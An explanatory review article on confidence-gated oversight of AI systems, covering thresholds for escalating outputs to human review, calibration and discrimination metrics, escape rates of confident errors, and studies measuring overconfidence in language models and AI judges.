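# Confidently wrong AI self-assessments and oversight that relies on model-reported uncertainty

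## How is a model's reported confidence used to oversee it?

AI systems now read invoices, moderate posts, grade schoolwork and write software in quantities too large for reviewers to check item by item. Organizations that want human control over this output have to choose which part to check, and they commonly choose based on the system's own confidence. High-confidence outputs take effect at once, while low-confidence outputs go to a person or to a stronger, more expensive model. This saves a lot of labor, and it works as long as the system is less confident when it is wrong. If the system is wrong but nearly certain, its error takes effect without review.

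*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software repair. A coding agent, an AI model that can read files, run commands and edit code on its own, had to fix an error in a login service. Before it started, a second agent built on the same model estimated a 72% chance of success. An agent watching the work in progress estimated 78%. A reviewing agent read the finished patch, judged it correct and complete, and estimated 92%. Another reviewer, instructed to look for bugs, still estimated 85%. The patch failed. If the engineer in charge had accepted any patch rated 90% or higher without reading it, the first reviewer's estimate would have let the broken patch into the codebase. The second reviewer's estimate would have sent it to a person, but with a threshold of 85%, that estimate would have let it through too.

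### Three designs

Engineers set a confidence threshold, the level at or above which an organization accepts a model's output without review. If the model's reported confidence is lower, the organization escalates the decision, sending it to a person or a stronger model instead of acting on it. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, explain that without a threshold, an agent either acts on every answer, including the wrong ones, or sends every answer to reviewers and can work no faster than they do.

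Commercial products offer this design. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, a help page for a service that extracts data from documents, says that a confidence of 0.95 means the extracted value is likely right 19 times out of 20. The page suggests using the score to decide whether to accept a value automatically or flag it for a person. *Amazon Augmented AI features* describes a review service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that lets customers send reviewers only the predictions below a confidence threshold, or a random sample. (AWS closed the service to new customers on July 30, 2026, but existing customers keep it; see AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*.) In content moderation, the choice between trusting the model and calling a reviewer recurs billions of times a day, according to Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Performance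 Predictors*.

A cascade replaces the reviewer with another model. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, defines it as a setup in which a cheap model answers first and, if its confidence is low, defers to an expensive one. The purpose is to save money. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) credits FrugalGPT, a system that learned confidence thresholds for a set of commercial models, with popularizing the idea.

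Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested a cascade at the education nonprofit Khan Academy. Small models judged whether students' explanations of their math met a rubric, in 2,100 decisions that human experts had also scored. After each judgment, the small model reported the probability, from 0 to 100, that its judgment was correct. If this number fell below a threshold, a larger model's score replaced the small model's. The best pairing of small and large models agreed with the human experts almost as well as its large model did alone (0.80 against 0.82 on kappa, which corrects for chance agreement) and cost 76% less. Another small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave only three distinct confidence values across all 2,100 decisions, and no threshold brought its cascade up to the large model's accuracy.

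That result is good for a budget but less so for oversight, because a cascade can run without any person involved, and the larger model never receives the cases the small one got confidently wrong.

In the third design, the model decides when to ask for guidance. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that agents already make this decision constantly, since an agent that calls a tool or commits a change has chosen not to stop and ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers half a million sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic took this as a sign of some calibration but warned that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. With this design there may be no number to inspect, because the threshold for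 asking exists only as a pattern in the model's behavior. An outsider has to infer it from many decisions, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did when they found that it varies widely between models.

### What the confidence number is

"Confidence" can refer to quite different quantities, and much confusion in this field comes from treating them as one.

Verbalized confidence is the probability of being right that a model states in its own output, such as "95%". The Khan Academy question asks for it. The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its answer, so it is easy to get for anyone who can prompt the model. Burleigh notes that Anthropic's API does not expose token probabilities and that OpenAI disables them for reasoning models such as GPT-5.4.

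Token probability is the probability a model gives to the words it produces. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and at each step computes a probability for every possible next token. Software can record the probabilities of the tokens produced and combine them into a score for the answer, often by averaging their logarithms, without asking the model anything. But the score measures how likely the wording was, and if a true answer has ten natural phrasings, its probability is split among them. Alves and Vermeersch stress that no quantity computed during generation is the probability that the answer as a whole is correct.

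Internal confidence signals come from a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while producing an output. Alves and Vermeersch trained a small linear classifier, with 2,305 parameters, to predict whether each answer was correct, using the final layer's activations at the answer's last token. This requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models do not have. Bachar and colleagues sort methods by the access they need: white-box methods use the internals, gray-box methods use output probabilities, and black-box methods use only what the model writes.

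Some systems use another black-box signal, agreement among repeated answers to the same query. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) lists agreement and output probability as usual bases for thresholds in production cascades. Measuring agreement takes more compute because the model has to answer several times.

Decision-only models, a newer kind of system, make these distinctions less clear. They return a choice among fixed labels with a probability for each, and no written answer. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, used five of them to judge whether a text contained a given type of error. If *p* is the probability of "contains the error", the confidence in the verdict is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, so with two labels it can never fall below 0.5. This confidence is a computed probability. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also asked a general-purpose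 model, gpt-6-sol, to state probabilities for its verdicts, which is verbalized confidence. Computed and verbalized probabilities look identical in a table of results.

Training can also affect the confidence a model reports. Developers usually take a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model towards outputs that a model of human preferences scores highly. A stated "95%" is part of the scored output, so RLHF could raise or lower that number without changing how often the model is right.

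### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency: of answers given 90%, about 90% are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. Liu and colleagues sort answers into ten confidence bins of equal width and compute

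ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as one half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

A model that is right 81% of the time and reports 81% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Alves and Vermeersch found something close to this in a small open model, Google's Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. Its verbalized confidence had an ECE of only 0.07 but an AUROC of 0.57. The classifier on its activations had a much worse ECE, 0.22, but an AUROC of 0.88. When they required 90% accuracy among the accepted answers, they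 could accept 85.5% of the workload using the classifier and none of it using verbalized confidence.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. If a score is consistently too high or too low, an engineer can use some graded answers to rescale it. Rescaling does not change the order of the answers, so it cannot help a score that ranks errors as high as correct answers. Discrimination is therefore the first property to check for a gate, although published results often lead with expected calibration error (ECE).

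### Counting the errors that get through

Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and the confidence threshold is 0.9. The model reports confidence of 0.9 or more on 800 decisions, 50 of which are wrong.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (confidence 0.9 or above) | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Escalated (confidence below 0.9) | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

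Coverage is the share of all outputs accepted without review, here 800 ÷ 1,000, or 80%. The 50 wrong decisions in the top row are confident errors, which are wrong outputs that skip review because their confidence is at or above the threshold. The accepted error rate is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, 50 ÷ 800, or 6.25%. The escape rate is the share of all errors that are confident errors, 50 ÷ 100, or 50%.

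An operator who hears "6.25% of what we accept is wrong" and one who hears "half of our errors are never reviewed" will probably reach different views of the same system. A simple identity connects the figures. Coverage times the accepted error rate gives confident errors as a share of all decisions, and dividing by the overall error rate turns that into a share of all errors:

escape rate = coverage × accepted error rate ÷ overall error rate

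With the numbers above, 0.80 × 0.0625 ÷ 0.10 = 0.50.

If confidence were unrelated to correctness, accepted outputs would be wrong as often as all outputs, and by the identity the escape rate would equal coverage. Accepting 800 decisions at random would let through about 80 of the 100 errors. The threshold let through 50, so it helped, but much less than one might infer from the accepted error rate of 6.25%.

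The escape rate can rise even as a model improves. Suppose a new version gets all 200 escalated decisions right and is otherwise unchanged. The overall error rate falls from 10% to 5%, and the accepted error rate stays at 6.25%. The remaining errors are all in decisions that nobody reviews, so the escape rate is 100%, and reviewers spend their time confirming correct work.

The example also works with a well-calibrated model. Suppose average confidence is 0.95 among the accepted decisions, where accuracy is 0.9375, and 0.70 among the escalated ones, where accuracy is 0.75. Treating each group as one bin, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.0125 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.02, which most people would call excellent, yet half the errors still get through. Overconfidence makes confident errors more common, but they would occur without it. A perfectly calibrated model that is 94% sure on each of 800 decisions should be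 expected to get about 48 of them wrong.

Studies also report confident errors as a share of all cases. In the table that is 50 ÷ 1,000, or 5%, which is easy to mistake for the accepted error rate. The three rates differed widely in Alves and Vermeersch's study. At a 95% accuracy target, their classifier accepted 62.1% of answers. The accepted error rate was 5%, and the accepted errors made up about 3% of all answers. Since 19% of all answers were wrong, the identity puts the escape rate at roughly 16%. Liu and colleagues report the share of errors made with confidence of 0.9 or more, which is the escape rate at a threshold of 0.9. Comparing studies therefore requires knowing what each one divides by and which threshold it uses.

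### Where to put the threshold

If the score is calibrated, the best threshold depends only on two costs. Let reviewing a decision cost *r* and acting on a wrong one cost *e*, with *e* larger than *r*, and assume that review settles the matter. For a decision with probability *p* of being right, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *e*. Review costs *r* whatever happens. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *e* is less than *r*, or in other words when *p* is above

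threshold = 1 − *r* ÷ *e*.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold uniquely minimizes expected cost. In one of their test cases, an error costs four times as much as a review. If a review costs $10 and an error costs $40, the threshold is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75.

If the model is overconfident by a constant 10 points, it reports 0.80 when its true chance of being right is 0.70. A reported 0.75 then means a true chance of 0.65, so an operator who keeps the threshold at 0.75 is in effect using 0.65. In general, a constant overconfidence of *b* lowers the effective threshold by *b*. A decision with a true chance of 0.70 now goes through at an expected cost of 0.30 × $40 = $12, when a review would have cost $10. The excess cost is *e* times the distance between *p* and the correct threshold, so it is small for decisions just below 0.75 and reaches $4 at 0.65. If decisions are spread evenly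 over that range, the total excess grows with the square of the bias, so doubling the overconfidence quadruples it.

An operator can correct for a model's known bias by adding it to the threshold only if the bias is consistent, and real biases seldom are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy from its escalation behavior. The average estimate was 80%, close to the actual 78%, but in individual conditions the estimates ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

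Bachar and colleagues choose the confidence threshold by testing instead of relying on the formula. They estimate the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and hourly wage, and the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave. Then they try thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 on held-out data and keep the one with the lowest cost. This is sensible when the score can't be trusted to be calibrated, but it requires graded examples that resemble the real work.

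Both approaches assign the same cost to every error, which is a serious simplification. Alves and Vermeersch contrast a wrong entry in a patient record, which is hard to reverse, with a mislabeled support ticket, which is easy to fix. The first is a consequential error, meaning one that would cause serious harm or cost if acted on, as judged by a stated severity standard. If such an error costs $10,000 and a review costs $10, the formula gives a threshold of 0.999. A model that answers in whole percentages cannot report 99.9%, so the operator must either review everything or accept whatever the model marks "100%". The second option seems hard to defend for high-stakes decisions.

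### Where these designs come from

These designs are much older than language models. They began with the reject option, which lets a classifier decline to classify. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow gave the optimum rule, which is to reject when the probability of the most likely label is below 1 minus the penalty for rejecting, where an error has a penalty of 1. If the penalty for rejecting is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that it then makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Selective prediction developed this into a trade of coverage for accuracy, and learning to defer hands the declined cases to a person. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) survey the field in *Machine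 Learning with a Reject Option* and warn that a rejector built on a model's confidence depends heavily on the quality of that confidence.

### What the designs assume

All of this rests on four assumptions, and a system can satisfy some of them while failing others.

The most basic requirement for using a model's reported confidence in oversight is that it be lower when the model is wrong. Otherwise, a confidence threshold reduces reviewers' workload and does little else. Whether this holds is an empirical question, and the answer differs by model and task. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) found that average stated confidence ranged from 0.83 to 0.95 across five models acting as healthcare agents and barely differed between correct and incorrect decisions.

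Designs that use verbalized confidence also assume that the model reports the doubt it has. The Gemma result gives some reason to question this, since a classifier could recover from the activations much of the information about correctness that the stated confidence lacked. Alves and Vermeersch conclude that the hidden state carries more of this information than the model can report when asked. That may be right, but their classifier learned from tens of thousands of graded answers, so the model may not have had the doubt in a form it could put into words. Results from a two-billion-parameter model are also weak evidence about much larger ones.

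Doubt must then lead to escalation. With a fixed threshold, ordinary software guarantees this by sending every output that scores below the threshold to review, but there is no such guarantee when the model itself decides when to ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that a model's estimate of its own accuracy is a poor predictor of how readily it escalates, so even a well-calibrated model might not escalate when it is unsure.

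Finally, the model has to behave in use as it did in tests. An operator picks the threshold on a sample of graded cases and then applies it to new ones, which may be harder or different. Alves and Vermeersch tried their classifier on six question sets it had not trained on. At the same threshold of 0.5, the accepted error rate rose from 5% to 12%. They could measure the rise because they had the correct answer to every question, but an operator who grades only escalated cases would have no record of it.

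## How often are models wrong when they say they are nearly certain?

A confidence threshold of 0.95 works only if answers marked 95% or higher are almost always right. In question answering, where researchers can check every answer against a key, recent models have been right much less often than that. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on about 3,100 questions from three sets, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), multi-step math problems (GSM8K) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The models rated their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The table shows the rating each model gave most often and how often answers with that rating were right, averaged over the three sets.

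| Model | Most common value | Share of answers given it | Right at that value | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 68% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro reported absolute certainty (100) for more than two thirds of its answers, and about one in five of those was wrong. The small gap between the last two columns matters more for oversight. Learning that Gemini had rated an answer 100 would have raised an operator's estimate of the chance that it was right from 78% to only 79%.

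The exact figures need some caution because they are not all consistent. Dai and Wang also report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini. But Gemini gave 68% of its answers a confidence of 100, and its accuracy on the rest was nearly the same, so its AUROC could not be much above 0.6 however well it ranked the remaining answers. At least one of these numbers must be wrong. Gemini's 75% accuracy on the math problems also looks low for such a strong model. If the grading marked some right answers wrong, then the answers Gemini gave a confidence of 100 were correct more than 79% of the time.

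Other data support the same conclusion, though. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro 2,503 true-or-false trivia questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Its stated confidence averaged 99.35%, so at most 6.5% of its answers could have had a confidence of 90% or less. It answered 84.9% of the questions correctly. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it.

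In 2023, Miao Xiong and colleagues compared ways of prompting models for their confidence. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports that this work found modest gains but persistent overconfidence. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) relays an example from the same work, in which a model may give one answer with 100% confidence and then, when asked again, a different answer with 95% confidence.

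### Clustering at the top of the scale

The models that Dai and Wang tested used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values on a scale from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Entropy measures how much information a report carries on average. It would be 6.66 bits if a model used all 101 values equally often, but it was 0.95 bits for Gemini, slightly less than for a fair coin toss.

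Gemini marks two thirds of its answers 100, and 21% of those are wrong. An operator cannot raise the threshold above 100, so they must accept all of those answers at that error rate or none of them. This clustering of confidence scores also makes calibration harder to measure. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang got an expected calibration error of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins holding equal numbers of answers, using the same answers and stated confidence.

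Part of the explanation seems to be that round numbers are common in the text models learn from. When Dai and Wang redefined the scale to run from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence at all, the models still reported values near the top instead of using the whole range. A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than the usual one for every model, so the usual scale does lose some information.

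Smaller models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, across 30 models, stated confidence is on average only weakly associated with confidence computed from output probabilities. It describes stated confidence as a lossy channel that carries some information about which answers are safer, although the numbers themselves are unreliable.

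### LifeEval and the hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to their main analyses in advance. They tested eleven models, all now well behind the most capable ones. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. They classed the other six as chat models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3, and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

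The models answered true-or-false trivia (BoolQ), science questions (SciQ), reading questions from the SAT, and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On multiple-choice questions, they gave a probability for every option, and the study used the probability of the favored option as the model's confidence. In a fifth set, HaluEval, the models rated answers presented to them as their own, about half of which were deliberately false. The sixth set, LifeEval, was new.

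Across all the sets, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, but the gap varied a lot. The table gives average stated confidence, then accuracy, for four of the models.

| Model | SciQ | SAT reading | BoolQ | LSAT logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% / 97% | 79% / 93% | 93% / 85% | 86% / 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% / 97% | 83% / 99% | 92% / 84% | 71% / 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% / 98% | 93% / 99% | 99% / 85% | 98% / 97% |
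| o3 | 83% / 98% | 76% / 98% | 83% / 86% | 82% / 97% |

On the easy sets, all four models were more accurate than their stated confidence implied. On the LSAT puzzles, GPT-4o was right about a third of the time but averaged 86% confidence, which was higher than its confidence on the SAT questions, where it was right 93% of the time. (The LSAT figures rest on just 86 questions, because the study kept only those that every model had answered in a usable format.) Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people show the same pattern of overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones, which is called the hard-easy effect.

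LifeEval isolates difficulty by asking the same question throughout, since different tests, such as the LSAT and a science quiz, also differ in many other ways. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The question gets harder as the margin narrows.

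The correct probability comes from US Social Security life tables. Let *q*(*i*) be the chance that someone who reaches age *i* dies at that age. A person now aged *a* survives to age *i* with probability

*S*(*i*) = (1 − *q*(*a*)) × (1 − *q*(*a* + 1)) × … × (1 − *q*(*i* − 1)).

The chance of dying at exactly age *i* is then *S*(*i*) × *q*(*i*). If the model guesses age *k* with a margin of *r* years, its true chance of being right is the sum of these products from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*. The study could therefore compare each stated probability with a known one, instead of with a single right or wrong outcome. The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average, and most models came within a few points of that.

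The models' stated confidence rose as the margin widened, but far too little. It averaged 34.2% with a margin of one year, when the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% with a margin of 20 years, when the true figure was 92.0%.

The study also measured how steeply overconfidence grew with difficulty, as a slope. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and a slope near 1 means that it barely falls. The chat models averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1, and its stated confidence averaged about 80% when its true chance of being right averaged 53%. The reasoning models averaged 0.17. Their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the chat models.

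Some of that advantage came from memorized life tables, which are public. An automated check found clear signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used specific table values in about 71% of their answers, and o3 in half. The two Claude Sonnet models almost never did, and their slopes stayed low (0.18 and 0.26) on answers with no sign of the tables, so the advantage looks real. But the judge in this check was Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models tested. Good calibration on one task also doesn't guarantee it on another, since the Sonnet models were badly overconfident on the LSAT puzzles, by 39 and 26 points.

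Michael and colleagues favor the simple explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. This would make models overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even without a general tendency toward overconfidence. A model would therefore have no single overconfidence figure, because the average depends on how many hard questions the test contains.

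### What the effect does to a threshold

Suppose a model is overconfident by 20 points on hard cases and underconfident by 10 on easy ones, and cases go to human review when its reported confidence is below 0.80. A hard case can then skip review with only a 0.60 chance of being right, while an easy case needs a 0.90 chance. Reviewers see easy cases that were probably fine, while hard cases that needed review take effect without it. If hard and easy cases are equally common, average overconfidence is 5 points, but raising the threshold to 0.85 to correct for it only moves the minimum chances to 0.65 and 0.95. To correct properly, the operator would need to know which cases are hard, which the confidence score was supposed to show.

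Overconfidence on hard questions does not always produce confident errors. On LifeEval's hardest questions, the models overstated their chances of being correct more than threefold, but their average stated confidence was only 34%. That is far below any sensible threshold for skipping review, so most of those answers would be reviewed. The danger is greatest when a model's stated confidence stays high on a hard task, as GPT-4o's did on the logic puzzles. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) finds the worst failures in similar cases, where accuracy is low and the model's token probabilities are spread over several answers, yet its stated confidence is high.

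### Frontier models on hard exams

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced 2,500 expert-written questions meant to be at the limit of academic knowledge. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists models' accuracy and their calibration error, based on stated confidence. This root-mean-square error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging, so large gaps count for more than in ECE. The first models tested answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80%.

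The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists leaderboard results for named models as of May 1, 2026. The last column below adds each model's accuracy to its calibration error. This sum is the highest the model's average stated confidence could have been, because the calibration error is a root mean square, which is never smaller than the plain average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
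|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38% | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67% | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79% | 87% |
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80% | 84% |

Calibration error is much lower in the top rows than in the bottom ones, but the last column shows no such trend. Much of the improvement probably comes from models getting more questions right while stating about as much confidence as before. Models can, however, reach similar accuracy with lower confidence. Another leaderboard entry has an accuracy of 46.5%, nearly the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its calibration error is only 20%, so its average confidence was at most about 67%.

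Newer models are more accurate. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80% on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions released in September 2026. A model with that accuracy could claim certainty on every answer and be only 20 percentage points overconfident on average. As accuracy rises, a low calibration error will therefore become weaker evidence that a model knows which of its answers are wrong. Calibration reporting also lags behind accuracy reporting. Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 46% for Sonnet 5.5 but does not list its calibration error.

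Results on the exam probably overstate how overconfident models are in ordinary use. Its organizers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, which favors questions that mislead models. The answer key also contains errors. In 2025, the research organization FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. When the key is wrong, a model that confidently gives the correct answer is counted as overconfident.

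### Confidence under opposition

Unlike an exam, a debate gives a model new evidence after it answers, because an opponent argues back. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates on six policy motions among ten models from early 2025 or earlier. Each debate had opening, rebuttal and closing speeches. After every speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add up to 100.

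The models' average confidence that they would win was 72.9% before they saw any opposing argument, 77.7% after the rebuttals, and 83.3% after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up claiming at least a 75% chance of winning.

A strong model has good reason to expect to beat a weak one, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. Average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When they told the models that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%. Telling models the odds evidently helps a lot, but few real tasks come with known odds.

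The design may account for some of the rise. Each model estimated its chances after writing its own speech but before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round, so it had always just read its own best case. Arguing an assigned side might also make a model sound sure of it. Neither effect makes the estimates consistent, since a model should allow for the speech it hasn't seen. People aren't obviously better. College debaters in an earlier study put their chances at 65% on average, though their estimates varied far more than the models' did.

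The same inconsistency appears when models have no opponent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models' total confidence across four mutually exclusive answers to a question averaged more than 100% with every measurement method it used.

### When stated confidence is informative

Some results are much better. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) asked models from two families the same 100 trivia questions. After correcting for errors in the benchmark, it found that stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Agreement among repeated answers did clearly worse, at 0.765 and 0.790, partly because the models sometimes gave the same wrong answer every time.

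The AUROC estimates rest on only nine errors from one model and eight from the other, so a few more confident mistakes would have lowered them noticeably. If an AUROC of 0.95 held up on more data, the scores would make a very good gate. The scores also depended on wording. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers with equivalent prompts, 4% to 9% of the decisions at a threshold of 0.8 flipped between acceptance and review.

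Reasoning before answering helps as well. Podolak and Verma tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 270 questions and controlled how much it wrote before answering. With no reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy from 41% to 63%. On questions that only required recalling a fact, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but hardly changed accuracy, so better answers don't explain the whole gain. Podolak and Verma think the model has to write out alternatives before it can report how unsure it is.

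The benefit of reasoning may not extend to every task, since Prasad and Nguyen found no sign that reasoning models were less overconfident in debates. In Podolak and Verma's study, the model's stated confidence after reasoning still averaged about 80% when it was wrong and about 95% when it was right. A threshold of 0.9 falls between those averages, but the number of errors it would stop depends on how widely the model's confidence in wrong answers varies around 80%.

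## What share of all errors passes a confidence threshold?

Measuring what share of errors a threshold stops requires counting the errors on both sides of it. Researchers have recently done this for AI judges, which are models that assess other models' output. Judges are a useful case because they are often the last check, so nobody is likely to review a confident verdict.

Liu and colleagues counted the errors that passed a confidence threshold in their test of hallucination detection, which had 9,852 cases of five types, including factual errors and broken instructions. GPT-6 Sol, the general-purpose model in the test, stated a confidence of 0.9 or more for 88% of its decisions, and these included 69% of its errors. A threshold unrelated to correctness would have let through 88% of the errors. Dividing the escape rate (0.69) by the coverage (0.88) gives about 0.78, so the error rate among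 accepted decisions is about 78% of the model's overall error rate.

Suppose a judge with these rates makes 1,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. The threshold accepts 880 decisions, 138 of them wrong, and sends 120 to review, 62 of them wrong. More than twice as many errors would take effect without review as would reach reviewers. But reviewers could easily conclude that the threshold was working well, because they would find an error in about half the cases they opened.

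The decision-only models did better, though by varying amounts. GPT-6 Luna gave 65% of its decisions a probability of 0.9 or more, but only 77% of those were right, and they contained 47% of its errors. The other four models made between 10% and 30% of their errors at that level. The model with the lowest share, Cloudflare's clef, reached 0.9 on only a quarter of its decisions, so an operator using it with this threshold would have to review the other three quarters.

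### Escape rates of AI judges

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) published similar counts for more models in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. They compared JEV, a decision-only model sold by TypeSafe AI, with fourteen general-purpose models. The general-purpose models received the same instructions and had to return a verdict and a probability for each possible label, without an explanation. On RewardBench, the models had to choose the better reply in each of 1,500 pairs of chatbot replies. On JudgeBench, they had to choose the correct answer in each of 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, math and code.

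The table gives results from both studies at a threshold of 0.9. "Stated" means verbalized confidence, and "computed" means a label probability from a decision-only model. The last column is the escape rate divided by the coverage.

| Model | Confidence | Task | Cases | Coverage | Escape rate | Share of error rate left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Stated | Hallucination detection | 9,852 | 88% | 69% | 78% |
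| GPT-6 Luna | Computed | Hallucination detection | 9,852 | 65% | 47% | 72% |
| clef | Computed | Hallucination detection | 9,852 | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| JEV | Computed | RewardBench | 1,500 | 77% | 21% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated | RewardBench | 1,500 | 67% | 14% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stated | RewardBench | 1,500 | 87% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stated | RewardBench | 1,500 | 94% | 53% | 57% |
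| Qwen3.5 27B | Stated | RewardBench | 1,500 | 92% | 73% | 79% |
| JEV | Computed | JudgeBench | 350 | 39% | 12% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Stated | JudgeBench | 350 | 51% | 13% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Stated | JudgeBench | 350 | 85% | 25% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Stated | JudgeBench | 350 | 85% | 68% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Stated | JudgeBench | 350 | 78% | 67% | 86% |

Every threshold here removed some errors, but the number varied widely. Claude Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts were wrong about a quarter as often as its verdicts overall, while the threshold barely helped for Qwen3.5 on JudgeBench. Whether the probabilities were computed or stated does not explain the difference, since computed probabilities worked well for JEV and poorly for GPT-6 Luna, and stated probabilities gave both the best and the worst results.

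A few escape rates in Li and colleagues' full results are even lower, but for uninteresting reasons. GPT-4.1 mini made only 3% of its JudgeBench errors at a confidence of 0.9 or above, because it was that confident in just 28 of its 350 verdicts. Qwen3.6 had an escape rate of 6% on RewardBench, but nearly half of the outputs counted as errors were malformed or failed and had no usable confidence. Among its valid outputs, the rate was about 11%.

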